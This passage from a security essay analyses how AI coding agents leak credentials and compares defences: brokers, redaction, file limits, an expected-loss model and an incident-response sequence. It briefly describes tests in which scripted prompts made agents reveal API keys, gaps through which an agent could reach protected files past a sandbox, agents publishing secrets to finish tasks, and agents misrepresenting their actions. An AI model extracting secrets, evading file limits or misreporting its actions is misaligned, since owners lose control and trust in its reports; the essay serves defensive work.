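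An agent can also leak a credential without an attacker. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) includes 15 test tasks in which an agent has a good reason to read a credential, such as repairing a database connection. Later in the same conversation, the user asks for something unrelated, such as a guide for new employees. The credential is still in the text the model works from, and the agent may copy it into the guide.

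Telling an agent to be careful is not a reliable way to prevent leaks. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026), a review of research on AI coding, finds that prompting alone does not reliably change how models write code. It is safer never to give the model the key.

A credential broker makes this possible. The broker is a separate program that holds the keys and adds them to the agent's requests. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a version for agents that run in a sandbox, an enclosed environment with limited access to the rest of the computer:

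1. The agent sends a request to a service such as GitHub. Where the key should be, the request has a harmless placeholder.
2. The broker, which runs outside the sandbox, intercepts the request and checks whether it has a credential for that service.
3. The broker replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
4. The service's answer goes back to the agent.

If the agent commits its settings or prints them in a chat, it reveals only the placeholder. The key never enters the prompts, so there would be nothing to steal from them in a decoy study like Dragos's.

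A broker can also restrict what the agent does with a key. For the online version of Claude Code, Anthropic gives the agent a limited credential that works only with its Git broker, which checks the agent's request before using the real credential. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a system for healthcare that places a broker next to each agent and limits the destination, number and size of its requests. An earlier audit of those agents found keys scattered across settings files, including some that any user of the machine could read.

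### What tests of brokers have found

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) reports the most detailed test. Its broker gives the agent a permit for one kind of action, such as sending a particular form of request to one address. The permit expires, has a limited number of uses and works only in the session that requested it.

The researchers used scripted prompts to try to make the agent reveal an API key. The agent revealed the key in every trial when it held the key directly, and in none when it used the broker. The broker also completed every legitimate request and added a median of 0.149 milliseconds to a web request, too little for anyone to notice.

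The test is less informative about other risks. None of the systems revealed a key for logging in to remote machines or used a credential for an unauthorised purpose, with or without the broker, so the test can't show whether the broker prevents these problems. Judging by the published error margins, there were also only about 100 trials of each kind, and all of them used fixed scripts rather than ordinary programming work.

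In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their company, Corvic AI. They searched the agent's environment for keys and sent requests to unrelated websites to see whether the broker would attach a key. All 16 checks had the expected result. A separate connection failed because someone had configured the broker to send a key in the wrong part of the request, but no key leaked.

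Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats on a scale up to 25, with and without the broker. With the broker, the score for a user pasting a secret into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, while the score for a key with too many permissions fell only from 20 to 15. The scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the reasoning is sound. If a key permits deletion, an agent can delete data through the broker without seeing the key.

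Neither test measures how many leaks a broker would prevent in everyday use. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (November 2026) notes a lack of benchmarks for leaks under realistic development conditions and lists brokers as an open research topic. *CredLeakBench* (2026) compares seven models, but its agents open web pages, answer emails and submit passwords in a simulation, so its results may not apply to coding agents. The case for brokers therefore rests mainly on their design, which prevents an agent from publishing a key by never giving it the key.

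### File limits and redaction

Some programs need to read a key themselves, for instance when a developer tests a connection to a payment service. *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem*, by the security vendor Formal, points out that Claude Code can read the environment variables of the session that starts it, even inside a sandbox. Formal recommends separate credentials for development, testing and live systems, so that a leak from the agent's session doesn't expose the live system.

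Owners can also forbid the agent to open certain files. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* denies the agent's own tools access to sensitive files and stops commands from reading files outside the project. It also removes credentials from the environment variables before the agent starts and requires a person to confirm each push.

Such limits are hard to make complete. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) examines how to hide part of a scientific program's code from an agent that has to build the program. It lists 15 ways the agent could get at a protected file, and the permission rules and sandbox together left five of them open. Most of these results come from analyzing the rules, and Roy saw only two of the 15 refused in practice. The case is also harder than most because the program couldn't be built without the hidden files, whereas an owner can usually move a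 key out of the project altogether.

Redaction is a further safeguard for keys that the agent reads anyway. A program removes credentials from the session's text before it is sent to the AI provider or stored, for example in the traces that Cursor kept.

Redaction that replaces every secret with a label such as API_KEY can make an agent useless, because the model may act as if the key were missing or write a command that doesn't work. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a program that instead replaces each secret with a fake one in the same format. The program keeps the real value on the user's computer and puts it back only when a local command needs it.

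A test of SlotGuard used 852 credentials planted in 200 artificial sessions. When secrets were replaced with labels showing their type, 23.5% of the credentials still leaked, mainly because some keys were split into pieces or embedded in other text. None leaked with SlotGuard. In a separate test of 200 tasks with four models, agents completed only 2.5% of tasks with simple redaction and 89.5% to 100% with SlotGuard, close to their results without redaction.

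The zero applies only to the kinds of secret the researchers planted. Xia and Park acknowledge that their program can miss sensitive text, and they haven't tested it on records from real companies. Redaction, like scanning, works only if it recognises the secret. A broker doesn't need to recognise secrets because it keeps them out of the text.

### Old services, friction and the broker as a target

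Many older services accept only a permanent key, so their customers can't switch to short-lived tokens. They can still put the key in a broker, which keeps it out of the agent's code and prompts. Ganesan notes that the key remains a bearer token, so anyone who steals it from the broker can use it anywhere. Using a broker is still better than keeping a copy of the key in every developer's settings file.

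Friction is a more serious objection, because people switch off protections that get in their way. Roy counted 64 refusals in seven weeks of normal work. In 54 of them, the agent had joined several commands together, and the software refused them all even though only one was forbidden. The list of rules also grew from 14 to 586 in five weeks.

However, a firm boundary can reduce friction if it replaces requests for permission. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them carefully. After the company added a sandbox, requests fell by 84%. A broker should have a similar advantage, because nobody needs to approve access to a key that the agent can't read.

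Brokers also add delays. By default, Docker keeps a copy of a key from a password manager for 55 minutes. If the owner replaces the key in the password manager and revokes the old one, the broker may keep sending the old key until the copy expires.

The strongest objection to a broker is that it puts many long-lived keys in one place. Attackers have already targeted similar systems. Kenney and colleagues recount that in June 2024, Hugging Face disclosed that it had detected unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted apps. In March 2026, tampered versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that passes requests to AI models, were on PyPI for about 40 minutes. An analysis of records on 2,188 affected organisations, cited by the security company Vectra AI, found that the thieves had begun collecting data five days before that.

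A broker is still easier to defend than keys scattered across many agents. It doesn't have to follow instructions in documents or web pages, so an attacker can't redirect it with a hidden prompt. It can log each use of a key, and the owner can replace a key in one place. But these advantages depend on keeping the broker's software simple and separate from the agent. Jin and colleagues assume that no attacker has full control of the computer running their broker, because such an attacker could read the keys from its memory. A broker that uses short-lived credentials wherever a service supports them would also leave fewer permanent keys to steal.

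## Responding to a leak caused by an agent, and where to put the effort

An owner who uses a broker still has keys that can leak, and has to divide a budget between preventing leaks and responding to them. In a simple model of AWS keys on GitHub, disabling a leaked key within one minute prevents about 93% of the abuse that would occur if the owner took two days, while disabling it after ten minutes prevents only about 29%. People can rarely act within a minute, so software has to disable the key. People should spend their time finding out what else the agent exposed.

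### A model of expected loss

Suppose that, without prevention, people and agents would accidentally publish N live credentials a year. Prevention stops a share p of these leaks. Each remaining leak does harm if someone abuses the credential while it still works, which happens with probability F(C), where C is how long the credential keeps working after it becomes public. C is the containment time or the credential's remaining lifetime, whichever is shorter.

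expected loss = N × (1 − p) × F(C) × loss per abused key

The example below uses AWS keys on public GitHub, where researchers have the best measurements of time to first use. Most of the inputs are still assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted leaks a year (N) | 100 | Assumed |
| Share that prevention stops (p) | 50% | Measured roughly, for key formats that GitHub blocks (Truffle Security) |
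| Loss per abused key | $10,000 | Assumed |
| Keys used within 1 minute | 5% | Assumed; Codatus measured 0 of 15, but Comparitech recorded a use after one minute |
| Keys used within 10 minutes | 50% | Assumed; most first visits in the Codatus test came at about eight minutes |
| Keys used within 5 hours | 60% | Assumed; Codatus measured 53% to 70% for keys public for up to 12 hours |
| Keys used within 2 days | 70% | Assumed; the top of the same range |

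With these inputs, 50 keys become public each year. The next table gives two estimates of the loss. The high estimate counts every first use as abuse. The low estimate assumes that one in 20 used keys leads to abuse. This is close to the Codatus result, where visitors went beyond a validity check with two of the 32 to 42 keys they used.

| C | Real case with a similar time | Keys used | Loss, high estimate | Loss, low estimate |
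|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | AWS's quarantine in Xebia's test | 2.5 | $25,000 | $1,250 |
| 10 minutes | None measured | 25 | $250,000 | $12,500 |
| 5 hours | AWS's quarantine in the Codatus test | 30 | $300,000 | $15,000 |
| 2 days | CISA's AWS keys, counted from the takedown | 35 | $350,000 | $17,500 |

The dollar amounts are only as accurate as the assumed $10,000. The ratios between the rows are more reliable, because N, p and the loss per key multiply every row equally. Whatever their values, cutting C from two days to five hours avoids 14% of the abuse, and cutting it from ten minutes to one minute avoids 90%.

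The ratios depend on F(C), which varies with where the key leaks. Truffle Security saw no use of its Bitbucket decoy in 48 hours, and the thieves in Dragos's experiment sometimes waited for hours. As an invented example, suppose that in such places thieves abuse none of the keys within a minute, 1% within ten minutes, 10% within five hours and 40% within two days. An owner who responds in five hours instead of two days avoids 75% of the abuse, while cutting the response from ten minutes to one prevents the abuse of only half a key a year.

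A response within hours can therefore still help when a credential leaks in a place that attackers watch less closely, although it does almost nothing to stop a stranger from using an AWS key leaked on GitHub. A one-minute response gives the best result in both cases.

Two days is also faster than most owners manage. In Leon's study, 74% of leaked keys still worked after a month. For those keys, C may be years, and F(C) keeps rising as AI agents make old keys easier to check.

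### What late revocation still saves

So far every abused key costs the same, no matter how long the thief has it. Many losses grow with time:

loss per abused key = initial loss + hourly loss × (C − time to first use)

Suppose a thief does $2,000 of damage at once and then runs up $200 an hour in cloud charges. Both amounts are invented. If abuse starts eight minutes after the leak, or within the first minute for the few keys in the top row, the high estimate becomes:

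| C | Length of abuse | Loss per abused key | Loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | Under 1 minute | About $2,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | $2,007 | $50,000 |
| 5 hours | 4 hours 52 minutes | $2,973 | $89,000 |
| 2 days | 47 hours 52 minutes | $11,573 | $405,000 |

Cutting C from two days to five hours now avoids 78% of the loss, although it prevents only 14% of the abuse. The losses in the lower rows of the table are slightly too high, because some thieves would arrive more than eight minutes after the leak.

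The saving is much smaller if the thief wants data. Someone who copies a customer database in the first few minutes has done most of the damage, and the owner can't undo it by revoking the key that afternoon. Revoking the key still keeps out anyone who tries it later, and peternovakdev concludes from the Codatus test that only rotating the key will keep them out.

### What changes when an agent causes the leak

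An agent that runs continuously can leak a key at any hour, but a team that works 40 hours a week is present for only 24% of the week, so about three in four of the agent's leaks happen when nobody is at work. A key that leaks at 6 p.m. on Friday stays live for 63 hours if nobody reads the alert until 9 a.m. on Monday.

Agents can also repeat one mistake many times. The default way of saving approved commands, which Smith describes, put secrets in 1,994 repositories, and at one company more than a dozen agents used the same workaround for publishing screenshots. The N leaks in the model are then not independent. The average for the year may stay the same, but 100 keys could leak in one afternoon. If each key takes one person 20 minutes to revoke, two people would need almost 17 hours to revoke them all.

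One agent session may expose several keys. GitGuardian found more than ten secrets on 44% of the machines it examined that were compromised in the Shai-Hulud 2 supply-chain attack, and more than 100 on 5%. These machines may not be typical, but an agent that can read a developer's files can reach a similar collection. The key that triggered the alert may be only one of those the agent copied.

The agent's account of what it did may be wrong. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five agencies from the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, warns that agents can misrepresent their actions. It recommends several independent monitoring systems that compare an agent's reports with system logs. For a leaked key, this means checking the agent's account against the Git history and the issuer's records.

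Copies of the key may remain in places that a developer wouldn't normally search, such as the agent's saved memory, the session log and the AI provider's stored prompts. If the key is still in the agent's memory, the agent can publish it again later.

A leak caused by an agent may involve no attacker. Kovrr's *Agent Incident Response* (2026) argues that containing such an incident takes minutes, while working out what kind of incident it is and what the agent did takes longer. Kovrr, which sells software for measuring cyber risk, is probably right about the investigation, but it underestimates how hard containment can be. CISA needed about 48 hours after the takedown to replace its AWS keys.

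### A response sequence

The order below puts the steps that stop further damage before those that explain it.

1. Disable the leaked credential, without deleting it if the issuer allows that. Nothing else stops a stranger who has already copied it. Owners can report a leaked GitHub access token directly from an alert, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning* (2024), and GitHub then revokes it and emails the token's owner.
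2. Stop the agent's session and suspend its other credentials. The agent may still be publishing files, and a new key would leak the same way. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains why this takes two actions. Ending a task may leave a token that the agent has already obtained valid, and revoking a credential doesn't stop work that is under way.
3. Preserve the session's records, including its prompts, commands, results and saved memory. Many agents run in temporary environments that disappear when the session ends, so the owner should pause the environment or copy it before deleting anything. The copy will contain secrets and needs restricted access.
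4. Search every place where the agent could have copied the key: other repositories and branches, pull requests, logs, chats, saved memory and the AI provider's records. Copies of a disabled key are harmless in themselves, but they show who received the agent's data and which other keys were next to it. The search also reveals whether other agents made the same mistake.
5. Check the issuer's logs for every use of the key between its publication and the moment it stopped working. The owner needs to look for new users, new keys and copied data, which revocation doesn't undo.
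6. Notify everyone affected. People whose own keys leaked should hear first, because they have to start at step 1 themselves. In the Together AI case, TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* notes, the outsider tested secrets found in customers' prompts.

OpenAI advises responders to revoke the narrowest authority affected, whereas step 2 suspends all the agent's credentials. The two differ mostly in timing. In the first minutes nobody knows which keys the agent read, and a suspension is easy to reverse. Once the owner can tell from the records which keys were never in the session, they can restore those and replace the rest.

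Some guides put revocation much later. GitGuardian's *What to do if you expose a secret* makes rotation the sixth of eight steps. The responder first finds out what the key opens, how sensitive the data is, whether anyone has used the key, whether data has leaked, and what revocation will break. The guide warns that a hasty revocation can turn a minor incident into a full outage, and that downtime sometimes costs more than the leak would have.

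That order makes sense for a key that leaked only inside a company, where F(C) is small. For an AWS key on public GitHub, a team would still be on the early steps when a stranger first tried the key. GitGuardian lets solo developers and others who know the effects of rotation go straight to rotating the key, so an owner who has already listed what depends on each key can revoke first and still address the guide's concern.

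The *AI agent incident response runbook* from Reco, a security vendor, also places revocation sixth, but within the first 15 minutes. The responder first records the time, identifies the credential, exports its permissions, saves the logs and checks for active misuse. This order is sensible because some of this information can disappear when access is revoked. But if those tasks take ten minutes by hand, someone will typically have already tried a key leaked on GitHub. A script can save the permissions in seconds and then disable the key.

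According to the UK Ministry of Justice's *Incident on 2025-07-23* (2025), at 15:35 someone pushed a plan file from Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud systems. The file was binary, but anyone could unzip it and read a GitHub token and other credentials. An engineer noticed at 16:08. By 16:48 staff had found more secrets, including database credentials, and at 17:05 they were still sorting through the tokens. They recorded the incident as repaired at 12:34 the next day, more than 20 hours after the engineer noticed the leak.

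Almost 21 hours passed between the push and the repair, and detection took 33 minutes of that, or less than 3%. Staff may have revoked some of the credentials well before the final entry, so 21 hours is an upper limit for those. Even so, faster detection would have saved little time. A list of which keys existed and what used them might have saved much more.

### How the sequence compares with official guidance

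*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025) is the current incident response advice from NIST, the US standards institute, published as revision 3 of its Special Publication 800-61. It contains no procedure for leaked keys, because NIST decided that technical details now change too often and vary too much for a single fixed document. It therefore offers no evidence for the exact order of the six steps, but it supports most of the reasoning behind them.

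Nelson and colleagues suggest that organisations consider letting software perform some containment actions automatically and authorising outside providers, including cloud companies, to contain certain incidents for them. Their example of an incident for outside providers is a flood of malicious traffic, but the same arrangement fits an issuer that disables leaked keys. They also want human responders to be able to choose and carry out containment actions themselves.

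They warn against deliberately leaving an attacker active to gather evidence, because the attacker could gain more access or compromise other systems. This supports disabling the key before studying who has used it. The same document supports steps 3 and 4, because it tells responders to preserve the integrity of incident data and to look for signs of compromise beyond the systems they already know about. A superficial search can let an incident continue unnoticed.

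The guidance differs from the sequence in two places. Under the guidance, responders should first verify that an incident has occurred, and GitHub's checklist for leaked secrets also begins by confirming the leak and testing whether the secret is active. An owner can safely skip these checks when a key in a recognised format is on a public page, because disabling a key that is already inactive breaks nothing.

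Notification also starts earlier in the NIST document, where the response team contacts the people it needs as soon as it has analysed and prioritised the incident. An owner should therefore start step 6 early, even though it will be the last to finish. Legal deadlines may also require an early start. The Cloud Security Alliance says that two EU laws, NIS2 for essential services and DORA for finance, may already oblige organisations to report incidents involving AI.

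### Which steps can run automatically

Software can carry out the first three steps without waiting for a person if the owner has approved the actions in advance. It can also start the searches in step 4 and collect the logs for step 5. A person should judge whether a request in those logs came from a thief, a researcher or the owner's program, and decide what to tell customers.

OpenAI, which sells agents, would similarly limit automated responses to well-defined containment actions approved beforehand, and leave serious or ambiguous incidents to people. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a human to approve any high-impact action by an agent, and want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when approval is necessary. Disabling a production key could well count as high-impact. An owner can follow both sets of advice by deciding for each key, before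 any leak, whether a program may disable it without further approval.

Whether an agent should be able to revoke a key it has leaked is a harder question. An agent that detects its mistake can identify the key it published and could act before anyone has sent an alert. But the gain in speed is small, since a separate program in Truffle Security's demonstration needed only 12 seconds. Agents also often fail to recognise the mistake. Those that published screenshots did so on purpose, to finish their tasks.

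Permissions are a bigger obstacle. The agencies' guidance prohibits agents from modifying their own privileges. This rule is probably meant to stop agents from gaining access, whereas disabling a key only removes access. But a role that can disable keys can often create them too. An attacker who hijacked the agent with hidden instructions could shut down the owner's systems or issue a new key. The agent might also report that it had revoked a key when the request had failed.

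A safer design only lets the agent report a leak. The agent sends the key's ID to a separate program, which can disable keys but can't create them and accepts only the IDs of that agent's keys. The program disables the key, confirms with the issuer that it no longer works, and alerts a person. A hijacked agent could then cause an outage only in systems that depend on its own keys.

### Prevention as the main defence

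GitHub, which sells a product called Secret Protection, argues that the easiest protection is not to leak anything. Prevention lowers the loss regardless of F(C) and the loss per key, and it works even when nobody is watching. Raising p from 50% to 75% halves the loss in every row of the first loss table.

Prevention also saves labour. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) estimated that blocking 17,000 potential leaks had saved customers more than 95,000 hours of work, or about 5.6 hours per leak. This is a seller's estimate, but the order of magnitude is plausible. At that rate, the 50 public leaks in the model would take 280 hours a year to clean up. At $100 an hour, that is $28,000, which is more than the $17,500 that abuse costs in the low estimate with a two-day response. For a company whose leaked keys are rarely abused, saved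 work may be the best reason to prevent leaks.

But a block would have to stop nearly all leaks to match fast revocation. An owner who takes two days to respond would need to block 96% of attempted leaks, up from 50%, to have the same loss as an owner who revokes keys within a minute. GitHub's block stops far fewer than that, even for the formats it recognises. A broker might reach 96% for the keys it holds, but nobody has measured this in everyday work. Prevention also doesn't help with keys that are already public.

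### Detection as the main defence

Owners can't respond to leaks they don't know about, and some leaks happen where no scanner can look. Dragos found the prompt thefts only because it had planted decoys. In 2018, Bourke and Grzelak argued for decoy AWS keys, partly because the keys can be placed almost anywhere, from a developer's desktop to old chat messages. Their employer, Atlassian, doesn't sell decoys. Other supporters of leak detection have a greater financial interest: Thinkst and Tracebit sell decoys, GitGuardian sells scanning, and Codatus plans to sell alerts about repositories that become public.

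In the model, detection reduces the loss only by shortening C, so its value depends on how much of C passes before the leak is detected. In the Ministry of Justice leak, instant detection would have cut the time to repair by less than 3%. In the CISA leak, months passed before the agency learned of the repository, so an early warning that reached the right person could have prevented most of the exposure. An alert does not reduce the expected loss if the owner does not act on it.

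A decoy key alerts its owner to a leak only after the thief has started trying keys. The alert can help the owner shorten the abuse of a real key stored beside the decoy, but it will often come too late to prevent it.

### Revocation as the main defence

Of the three, only revocation stops a stranger from using a key they have already copied. Truffle Security, which sells scanners, and the cloud economist Corey Quinn argue that issuers should act faster. GitGuardian, in Help Net Security, argues for automated rotation, which it sells. Codatus reached the same conclusion about rotation, and is a little more credible because its planned product only sends warnings.

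In the model, a one-minute response to a leak on GitHub prevents 93% of the abuse that a two-day response allows, which is a strong reason to automate revocation there. The case for using manual revocation to prevent first use on GitHub is much weaker, and manual revocation mainly helps by shortening the abuse.

Automatic revocation works only if a program detects the key and identifies its issuer. If it covers half of the leaks and owners take two days to revoke the other keys, the average chance that a leaked key is used is 37.5%, the midpoint between 5% and 70%. The reduction in that chance then falls from 93% to 46%. An issuer also can't recover data that a thief copied in the first minute.

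### The keys that blocking and automatic revocation both miss

The model treats p and F(C) as independent, but GitHub's block and its reports to issuers both depend on recognising the key's format. A generic database password can get past the block, and GitHub has no issuer to report it to. Putting effort into both defences can therefore protect the same keys twice and leave others unprotected.

Suppose half of 100 attempted leaks involve recognised formats. The block stops 25 of them. Issuers disable the other 25 keys within a minute, and strangers use 5% of those, or 1.25 keys. The remaining 50 attempts, which involve unrecognised formats, all succeed, and the owner takes two days to respond. If strangers use 70% of these keys, they use 35, which is 97% of all the keys used.

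That share is probably too high, because thieves' scanners also have trouble with unusual formats. But if strangers used the unrecognised keys only a tenth as often, they would still use 3.5 a year, nearly three-quarters of the total. A perfect block for recognised formats would protect 1.25 keys a year. Moving half of the unrecognised keys to a broker would protect 17.5, or 1.75 under the lower assumption. The conclusion therefore holds even after a tenfold reduction in the least certain input, though by a small margin.

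An owner who runs agents should first turn on the block and let issuers act automatically, since both cost little. After that, the best use of money is probably to replace the permanent keys that agents can read. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, which have no products to sell, recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. OpenAI also recommends using short-lived credentials and keeping them out of the text the AI model reads.

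Expiry shortens C even if nobody notices the leak. A token that lasts five minutes would have expired before the earliest visit in the Codatus test, but not before the earliest visit in Comparitech's. It would also be useless to a thief who searched stolen prompts hours later.

An owner most needs a tested way to disable each key, and a list of what depends on it, for services that accept only permanent keys. Decoy keys are worth adding to prompts and session records, where neither GitHub nor the issuer can see a leak. The owner also needs to search old repositories separately for keys that leaked in earlier years, because no new block or token will stop those keys from working.
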